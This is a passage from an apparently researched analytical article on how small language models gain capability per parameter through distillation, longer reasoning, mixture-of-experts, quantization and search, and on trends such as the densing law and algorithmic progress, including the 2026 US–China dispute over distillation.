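The Chinese company DeepSeek clearly demonstrated the first kind in January 2025. According to its technical report on R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, the company collected about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1, and trained six smaller open models on them. One was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Epoch AI lists the distilled version at 62% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own chat version of the same model. OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier, scored 60%. The test has only 198 questions, so the two-point difference could easily be chance, but the 15-point gain is very unlikely to be. DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1 itself, so the distilled model closed about 60% of the gap between Alibaba's chat version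 and R1.

The extra training took very little compute. Even if every example had been 10,000 tokens long, one pass through all of them would have taken about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the original model, over 2,000 times as much. Distillation thus saved most of the compute DeepSeek's student would have needed to learn to reason, but not the compute Alibaba had already used to teach the original model language and facts.

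Other projects have used even less data. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams because they pay for an expensive answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

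According to the same report, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. The smaller model can still surpass its teacher on a given skill, because developers can filter out the teacher's wrong answers and add other kinds of training, as Microsoft did with Phi-4. The limits of distillation are harder to see on a benchmark, because developers may choose to distil the skills it tests. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely than large ones to be optimised for particular benchmarks, so their real-world performance may lag further behind than their scores suggest.

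### Reasoning for longer

A small model can also make up for its size by writing more before it answers. Developers teach this partly through reinforcement learning. They give the model problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and have it attempt each one many times. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. In DeepSeek's experiments, the model's reasoning grew longer as this training went on, and it began checking its earlier steps.

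Training a model to reason can raise its scores substantially without adding parameters. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 59% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data, 12 points more than the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B, which is the same size. Phi-4 scored 57.5%, while Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, a reasoning version that also went through a short round of reinforcement learning, scored 68.9%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released the same month that answers without a long chain of reasoning, scored 67%.

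These models make up for their small size by writing more tokens. A 14-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens does as much arithmetic as a 140-billion-parameter model that writes 1,000, but it needs only a tenth of the memory for its parameters. This tradeoff suits someone who runs a model on a phone and can wait for the answer. At 56 tokens a second, the speed of Gemma 4 E2B on a recent iPhone, 10,000 tokens take about three minutes. The tradeoff is worse for a company that serves millions of customers, because it pays for all that arithmetic.

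There is probably also a limit to how far longer reasoning can make up for a model's smaller size. Erdil expects larger models to gain more than smaller ones from the same increase in reasoning, because a small model may lose track of a long text or miss patterns needed to solve a hard problem. If this is right, small models will match large ones mostly on problems that need a moderate amount of reasoning.

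DeepSeek also compared reinforcement learning with distillation. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher, and the model scored 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. The distilled model of the same size scored 62.1% and took far less computation to train. Reinforcement learning can find solutions that no teacher has, but a small model with a good teacher seems to learn faster by copying it.

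### Using only part of the model

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, save arithmetic in training and in use. In each layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft built in 2024, a small network called a router picks two of 16 experts for every token, so only 6.6 billion of the model's 42 billion parameters are active at a time. The model scored 78.9% on MMLU, about the same as Phi-3-medium, an ordinary model with 14 billion parameters. Phi-3.5-MoE did less than half as much arithmetic per token as Phi-3-medium but needed three times as much memory.

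The savings from activating only some of a model's parameters grow with the model's size. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1, at 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With all 671 billion parameters active, the same training would have taken 18 times as much compute. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates about 50 billion of them, or 1.8%, according to the data-security company Druva.

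Mixture-of-experts lowers the price of a service much more than it helps people run models at home. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes. A company can share that memory among thousands of customers at once, because their requests use different experts and keep the chips busy. A single user would need just as much memory and leave most of it idle.

### Storing each parameter in fewer bits

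Quantization reduces the memory a model uses, rather than the amount of arithmetic it does. A common method divides the parameters into small groups and stores one scaling factor for each group. It then rounds each parameter in the group to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. Using 4 bits per parameter allows 16 values, and using 2 bits allows 4.

Storing each parameter in fewer bits also makes the model faster, because a phone has to fetch the parameters from memory again for every token. At 16 bits per parameter, Phi-3-mini takes up 7.6 gigabytes, so a phone whose memory delivers 50 gigabytes a second can generate at most about 7 tokens a second. At 4 bits the limit is about 26. Microsoft measured just over 12 with the 4-bit version on an iPhone 14, which the 16-bit version could not reach at 50 gigabytes a second.

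Anyone with a model's weights can quantize it with little or no new training, so open models often run on cheaper hardware soon after release. Quantization usually does little damage at 8 bits, but the damage grows as the number of bits falls, and it was considerable in PrismML's one-bit model. Overtraining may make the damage worse by leaving a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters, including rounding. Overtraining and quantization, the two most common ways to fit a capable model on a phone, could therefore work poorly together.

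### Looking things up

A model that can search needs fewer facts in its parameters. Microsoft illustrated this by asking Phi-3-mini about the Winter Olympics. The model answered incorrectly from memory, but gave a correct and more specific answer when it had search results. Other tools can replace skills such as arithmetic, which a model doesn't have to do itself if it writes a short program for the calculation.

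A model that uses search has to read the results, which takes computation. Phi-3-mini needs about 3.8 × 10¹³ operations to read 5,000 tokens of search results, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model to write a 270-token answer without searching. So search saves a lot of memory but not necessarily any computation. It also works offline only if the user keeps a collection of documents on the device. And the model has to choose suitable search terms and judge which results are reliable.

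### How many facts fit in a small model?

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, one of the Phi researchers, measured how much a model can remember. They generated biographies of fictional people so that they could control exactly how much there was to learn. A fact with N equally likely values contains log₂ N bits of information. Each birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so it contained about 16 bits. With the birthplace, university, subject and other details, each biography contained about 48 bits, not counting the name.

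Models of many sizes and shapes could store about 2 bits per parameter. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the calculation is:

- 4 billion × 2 = 8 billion bits, or 1 gigabyte
- 8 billion ÷ 48 ≈ 170 million invented biographies

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) instead used models trained on random data and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the same model could store 14.4 billion bits, or 1.8 gigabytes.

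By either estimate, this is a lot of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that 14 billion bits, the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model at their rate, would be more than enough for all the facts in the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Yet Phi-3-mini does badly at trivia.

The models stored 2 bits per parameter only when they saw each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 repetitions they stored about 1 bit, which halves the capacity of the 4-billion-parameter model to 4 billion bits. Many facts on the web appear far fewer than 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored about one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. This supports Microsoft's decision to remove old football results from Phi-3-mini's training data.

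Some methods for making models cheaper also affect this capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss when parameters were stored at 8 bits each, but at 4 bits the capacity fell to about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter, or 350 megabytes for the 4-billion-parameter model. Newer rounding methods may do better. A mixture-of-experts model that used under 9% of its parameters per token could store nearly as much as an ordinary model of the same total size. Capacity therefore depends on the total number of parameters rather than the number used per token.

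A model's capacity for facts thus grows in proportion to its number of parameters, and search is the only method above that gets around this limit. Reasoning seems to need far fewer parameters, which would help explain why Phi-4 could beat GPT-4o on science questions but not on obscure facts. Small models will probably take longer to match large ones on tasks that require remembering many details than on tasks that require reasoning, unless the details are easy to look up.

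### The need for a stronger model

Most methods for making good small models use a stronger model at some stage, as Phi-1's did, although only distillation requires one by definition. Reinforcement learning often starts from a model that has already learned to reason from another model's examples. Even search works better when the small model has been trained on examples of a stronger model using tools.

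Better model designs depend less directly on the frontier. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested which improvements also help developers with little computing power. Several did, with gains equivalent to using up to 3.5 times as much compute. But the most valuable improvements helped mainly in large training runs, so developers with little compute would have had trouble discovering them.

This dependence became a political dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic said that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts, as Lawfare reported. That is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's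 *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies accepted that distillation is also a common and legitimate technique, but described these campaigns as "the core" of the companies' strategy.

The agencies also questioned how cheap the Chinese models were. DeepSeek became famous for a model that reportedly cost $5.6 million to train. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the advisory's objection that this figure leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The objection is fair when estimating the cost of starting from nothing, but it matters less for predicting how capabilities spread, because the next developer can also distill a teacher model if one is available.

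Chen and Li reported the next day that China's Ministry of Commerce had called the accusations groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li also complained that the advisory gave no evidence. Chinese officials had been somewhat more accommodating in July talks. A US official told Reuters that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

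The same US official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The difference in resources makes the American view plausible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined, so their ability to stay close needs some explanation. But mixture-of-experts and longer training also save money, and neither requires copying an American model. DeepSeek's distilled model gained 15 points from copying R1 in a few weeks at most, but only because it was built on a strong model that Alibaba had already trained on 18 trillion tokens.

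The number of exchanges shows that distillation was widespread but doesn't measure how much it improved the models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied data, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the public disclosures do not measure distillation's contribution. The claim that distillation is the main cause therefore remains unproven. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If access becomes harder and the Chinese developers still keep pace, distillation was probably not the main reason they caught up.

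## Is capability per parameter rising, and how fast?

Better data, longer training and distillation all let a model do more with the same number of parameters. The best-known estimate of their combined effect is the "densing law", which researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest proposed in December 2024. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of parameters needed for a given performance halved roughly every three months. An extended version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, put the halving time at 3.5 months, which means capability per parameter rose about 11-fold a year. Other evidence suggests that this rate is about right for reasoning but far too fast for factual knowledge.

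### How the law measures density

Xiao and colleagues defined a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is their estimate of how large a model from a standard reference family would have to be to get the same test score. If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3. They compared sizes instead of raw scores because ten extra points may take twice as many parameters on one test and ten times as many on another.

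The team did not train reference models anywhere near that large. It extrapolated from much smaller ones:

1. It trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter.
2. It measured how badly each model predicted the answers to the test questions, including worked reasoning that GPT-4o had written. It then fitted a formula to these losses, with N for parameters and D for training tokens: loss = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β.
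3. Most of the reference models were too weak to beat random guessing, so the team used existing open models to link loss to test scores. The fitted curve is S-shaped and runs from d, the level of guessing, up to c + d, the highest attainable score: score = d + c ÷ (1 + e^(−γ × (loss − m))). Here γ is negative, since a higher loss means a lower score.
4. To convert a real model's score into an effective size, it ran both formulas backwards, with D fixed at 1 trillion tokens (D₀):

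- loss = m − (1 ÷ γ) × ln(c ÷ (score − d) − 1)
- effective size = ((loss − b ÷ D₀^β) ÷ a)^(−1/α)

Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open base models, meaning models that have not yet had any training to chat or follow instructions. The five tests covered exam knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama-1, which Meta released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, so it needed more than ten times as many parameters as the reference family. Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The team took the highest density achieved by each date and fitted a straight line to its logarithm, with t as the number of days since Llama-1:

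- ln(highest density) = A × t + B

A was about 0.0073, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ 0.0073, or 95 days. The later version covers 51 open models released up to April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. Its doubling time of 3.5 months corresponds to an A of about 0.0065.

On MMLU alone, density doubled about every 144 days before the release of ChatGPT and every 95 days afterwards. Xiao and colleagues attributed the acceleration to a surge of investment and the growing number of good open models that other researchers could build on.

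### From a trillion parameters to a phone

Suppose that an ability first appears in a model with 1 trillion parameters. If the law holds, the size needed for it falls as follows:

| Months later | Halvings | Parameters needed | Memory at 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 trillion | 500 gigabytes |
| 7 | 2 | 250 billion | 125 gigabytes |
| 17.5 | 5 | 31 billion | 16 gigabytes |
| 28 | 8 | 3.9 billion | 2 gigabytes |

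If the required model size halves every 3.5 months, the ability fits on one good graphics card after a year and a half and on a phone after a little over two years. If it halves every six months instead, fitting it on the graphics card would take two and a half years, and on the phone four.

The table also assumes that the original model had as much capability per parameter as the best models of its day. The largest models often have less, because their developers can't afford to train them for as long relative to their size. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, was one of the strongest open models of 2024 but not one of the most capable for its size. A smaller model can match a large model like this sooner than the table implies.

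Better chips add only slightly to the gains from better models. Computing power per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years, and Xiao and colleagues estimated that combining this with the rise in capability per parameter shortens the doubling time to 88 days. Memory, which usually limits the models a personal computer can run, has improved even less. The best-equipped MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes in both May 2024 and May 2026, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), yet the score of the best open model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis. Part of this gain comes from heavier quantization, since the newer model fits only when most of its parameters are stored at about 2 bits each.

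### Longer training counts as density

The effective size always refers to a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, regardless of how many tokens the real model was trained on. A developer can therefore raise a model's density just by training it for longer, without improving the data or design.

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, a model trained on only 1 trillion tokens would need between 50 and 80 billion parameters to reach the same loss, depending on how the constants are rounded. Longer training alone would then give a density of about 7 to 10. That is probably too high, because very long training helps less than the formula predicts, but the effect is still clearly substantial.

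MiniCPM-3-4B was trained on the same body of text as the reference models, so better text can't explain its density of 3. The remaining explanations are longer training, a better design or an error in the extrapolation. Xiao and colleagues credited the overall rise in density largely to more and better training data. They also found that shrinking a large model does not reliably make it denser. Of five small models made by pruning or distilling larger ones, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original, and the team suspected that the others had not been trained enough.

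Another way to separate the causes is to hold training compute fixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses scores for about 7,000 versions of language models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of training compute. On four of six tests, that score hardly changed between periods. The main exception was competition mathematics, where scores kept rising. If the same compute yields roughly the same score, then outside mathematics much of the gain per parameter must come from using more compute per parameter. There are counterexamples, at least among weak models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) lists Nvidia's Minitron 4B at 18.0% on MMLU-Pro and Google's Flan UL2 at 16.6%, although Minitron used only about one-fiftieth of the compute.

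A small model is just as easy to run whether its developer used clever methods or a lot of training compute, but the difference affects how long the trend can last. Training tokens per parameter have been growing about threefold a year, and each further increase takes more compute and improves the model less.

### Record holders, ceilings and leaked questions

The fitted line follows only the densest model at each date. This is useful for forecasting when an ability will first fit on a given device, but it gives little information about the typical model. The highest density also tends to rise as more models come out, even if the average stays the same. Because a record can never fall, the line's close fit (it accounts for 91% of the variation) is less impressive than it would be for independent measurements.

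*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, which rechecks a related paper, calls the densing law suspicious, partly because its reference models are tiny and come from the laboratory of the team behind the law, and partly because the analysis does not control for some obvious alternative explanations. It also raises the possibility that the whole trend might just reflect more compute going into small models. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added compute explains a large part of the trend, though not for mathematics.

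Converting scores to sizes also magnifies small errors. The S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the top, so on a test scored from 0 to 100%, one extra point at 95% changes the estimated loss about five times as much as one extra point at 50%. Converting loss to effective size magnifies the error again. If α is about 0.34, as in the Chinchilla formula, a 10% error in the part of the loss that depends on size becomes an error of about a third in the effective size. Density estimates therefore become nearly meaningless as models approach a test's maximum score, unless researchers replace the test with a harder one.

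Contamination can also distort these estimates, because a few points gained from leaked questions can turn into a large difference in effective size. Xiao and colleagues excluded chat models partly for this reason, but many developers also mix question-and-answer data into the main training, a problem they left for future work. Their sample included the Phi series, and the scores of Phi-1.5 and Phi-2 fell by 5 or 6 points on new arithmetic problems.

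The gains also appear on newly written tests, which are a fairer check because the models could not have learned the questions in advance. On *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand people's beliefs and intentions, Qwen2.5-7B beat Mixtral 8x7B, which came out nine months earlier and has about six times as many parameters. The densing law predicts almost exactly that reduction in parameters over nine months, though this is only one pair of models.

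A much larger sample gives a similar rate. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, used leaderboard scores for more than 5,000 open models, averaged over six tests. For each date, Puri calculated the 25th-percentile size of the models above a given score. For a score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year, or by half every 3.6 months. The method needs no reference models and does not depend on a single record holder, so the agreement with Xiao and colleagues is encouraging. But the two studies cover overlapping periods and share some tests. The 25th-percentile size can also fall simply because people upload more small models.

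### Reasoning improves faster than factual knowledge

A single doubling time averages over abilities that behave very differently. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated how much scores rose each month among open models of the same size:

| Test | What it mainly requires | Points gained per month | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 1.99 | 30 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.82 | 25 |
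| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 0.58 | 30 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 0.03 | 10 |
| Li's own questions | Facts, from common to very rare | 0.13 | 100 |

At the GPQA rate, scores for models of a given size rise about 24 points in a year. Part of that gain probably comes from newer models reasoning longer, which adds computation but no parameters. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only base models, and suggested that future versions of the law should base density on operations per answer instead of parameters.

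Li's own test has 1,400 questions, some about obscure facts such as the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Accuracy rose by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. If the density of factual knowledge had doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by 1.29 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the top of its 95% interval, 0.33 points a month, would mean a doubling time of about 14 months.

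This fits the limit of a few bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. If a model can't infer the year a museum opened from other facts it has stored, it has to store the year itself, which takes a minimum number of bits regardless of the training method. Most models don't use their full capacity, so better training could still help them store more facts, but Li's data show no clear sign of this between 2023 and 2026.

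The flat trend is more reliable than some of Li's other results. Researchers who rechecked the paper judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong, and found that the scoring program did not work as the paper described. But the trend stayed flat in every variation they tried, including one that adjusted for differences between companies. They also pointed out that Xiao and colleagues had not intended the densing law to cover factual recall. On this reading, Li's result shows a limit to the law's scope but does not refute it.

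The same split appears in Zhang and colleagues' data. They estimated the score that only the best 2% of 13-billion-parameter models would exceed. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, this score rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest level of a competition mathematics test. On MMLU-Pro, which requires more knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

### Frontier models shrank, then grew again

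A developer who gets more capability from each parameter can make the next model smaller, or keep the size the same and get a better model. The leading companies seem to have made their models smaller in 2023 and 2024, and open developers have since gone back to building larger ones.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | All |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | All |
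| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 200 billion (estimate) | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | All |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 50 billion |

If the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had continued, frontier models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil estimated that they had instead shrunk about tenfold, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had around 400 billion. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with at most 55 for GPT-4 Turbo, the model between them.

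Open models gave firmer evidence because their sizes are public. Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, performed better overall than the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, the size needed to match it fell at least 26-fold in that time, halving at least every 4.5 months. That rate is somewhat slower than the densing law's, under which 28 billion parameters would have been enough, but a model smaller than Llama 3.3 might also have matched GPT-4.

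Erdil attributed the drop in model size partly to overtraining and distillation, which became more attractive when demand jumped after ChatGPT. Longer reasoning also made it more valuable to generate tokens quickly. Developers had switched to the Chinchilla rule from an older one that recommended larger models trained on less text. But a company can make that switch only once, and Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, which he expected in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He also thought it more likely than not that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

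The trend did reverse among open models, but later than that. The largest open models passed 1 trillion total parameters, and in July 2026 Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, passed GPT-4's estimated size. *JFinBench* (2026) lists its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at the same size. The number of parameters used per token has not grown back, though. Kimi K3 uses about an eighth as many per token as Llama 3.1 405B.

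It is still unclear whether capability per parameter is rising in closed models. An early version of Li's paper used factual recall to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* rechecked this estimate and cut it to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. GPT-5.5 could therefore be anywhere from a seventh to more than four times the size of GPT-4. Li replied that the method cannot yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

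### A phone model against DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 73.2% on MMLU-Pro, the best result in the last period that *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* covers. Google DeepMind's phone model Gemma 4 E4B scored 69.4% with about 1/150 as many parameters. The densing law predicts an 11-fold reduction in parameters after one year and a 35-fold reduction after 18 months, so by this comparison small models are improving much faster than that.

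But the ratio depends heavily on which parameters one counts. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, only about 8 times as many as Gemma 4 E4B, which would imply slower progress than the law does. Gemma 4 E4B also reasons at length before answering and DeepSeek-V3 does not, and the two scores come from different testing procedures.

*JFinBench* avoids most of these problems by giving every model the same recent Japanese financial certification exams. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat the older Kimi K2.6 with about half of Kimi's 1 trillion parameters. Larger models still tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.82 between total parameters and scores across nine open models.

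Small models can gain the most on a single narrow task. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that models with under a billion parameters rivalled GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at identifying how the people and things in a text are related. The small models had been trained for that task, while the frontier models were given only a written description of it, without examples.

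## Who gains when training a given capability gets cheaper?

A small model can be cheap to run and still cost too much for most groups to train. Capability per parameter rose partly because developers used more compute to train small models, which doesn't make training more affordable. But the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability has fallen quickly, and so has the price of each operation. More groups can therefore build a model of a given quality, but the richest companies can use the same savings to build a better one.

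### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

Most discussions start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared how well hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text and how much compute their training took. The compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The estimate leaves out what developers do after the main training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions or to reason, so Epoch AI expects the full rate to be higher.

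Later estimates use benchmark scores instead, but a benchmark hard enough for today's models tells us nothing about those of 2022, which would all score near zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since two players who have never met can be compared through opponents they share. The team assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

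- score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is a property of the benchmark and depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. Having estimated every model's capability this way, the team related it to training compute:

- capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from using more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

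This estimate depends heavily on those 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 models alone give a 4-fold yearly fall, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give a 20-fold fall. A small k means that extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must explain more of the observed progress and the estimated rate is faster. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

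### Catching up with a level already reached

The spread of capabilities depends more on a slightly different rate, namely how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level falls after somebody has first reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, estimates this rate. For each of a series of score levels on Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks, it identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through their compute over time.

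The median level became 16 times cheaper to reach each year. The weighted average, using weights the author chose by judgement, was almost 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall in cost the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because followers can distil the leader's model and know that the goal is attainable. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate to isolate the effect of each model's own training. Someone forecasting who can build a given capability should include them, since the next developer will probably distil too.

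Some of the measured speed has little to do with better methods, though. The first model to reach a level may have used far more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with what seems to have been much less compute. Training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. The analysis also selects the model with the lowest estimated compute at each level, so an underestimate can easily create a false record. The rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests a lot of noise.

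Newer models also reason for longer, which moves some of the cost from training to use. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes so many more tokens that it costs more to use.

Companies also keep some of their methods to themselves. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* separates progress shared by all developers from advantages specific to particular companies. Between the earliest and latest periods in its data, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score 7.5-fold. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the reduction was roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate.

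The differences between companies were larger. In the same analysis, Microsoft needed about one-sixtieth of the compute that small developers needed for the same score. Some of Microsoft's advantage presumably comes from the Phi models' synthetic training text, since the figures leave out the compute that stronger models used to write it. A newcomer could copy part of this advantage by buying text from a stronger model, but would otherwise get something closer to the shared rate.

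### Do small trainers get the same gains?

All these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to rebuild the 2024 estimate, which implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, from its parts. They swapped individual components of a small modern model for older equivalents and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together, including the switch to the modern type of network, made a 7.9-fold difference. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold.

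Much of the missing gain appeared when the team varied the scale. Before 2017, language models were often LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, relate each token directly to the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes, all below 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

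The gap widens because the loss falls as a power of compute and the transformer has the larger exponent. Setting the two losses equal gives:

- gain = constant × compute^(1 − old exponent ÷ new exponent)

The gain grows with the budget if the new exponent is larger than the old one, and is the same at every scale if the two are equal, because the power is then zero. Extending the formula to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to transformers and a gain of about 3,360-fold from all the changes together. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over ten years.

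If this is right, large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small developers have. But the figure for 2023 is a long extrapolation from tiny models, and it is sensitive to the exponent for LSTMs, which few researchers have studied at scale. The small scale in this comparison, 10¹⁶ FLOP, is also extreme. Even Phi-1, which was trained on eight chips in four days, took about 40,000 times as much compute. A group that starts today will also use a transformer, so the biggest scale-dependent gain has already happened for that group.

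Newcomers' prospects depend on whether the next improvements also favour scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reported that three improvements that work at any model size together made a 165-million-parameter model 3.5 times more efficient. The transformer and its close relatives improved efficiency by 10 to 50 times or more, but only with a large budget. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, later estimated progress at about 1.6-fold a year with training data and model size fixed.

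Experiments that hold the data fixed may miss the main source of progress. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the measured progress might come from better data instead of new algorithms. The Phi experiments showed that better data can help even a model with 350 million parameters, and data is easier to copy than a large computing cluster. If data is the main cause, small developers are probably better placed than the experiments on network design suggest. However, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, according to the same review.

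### Cheaper chips

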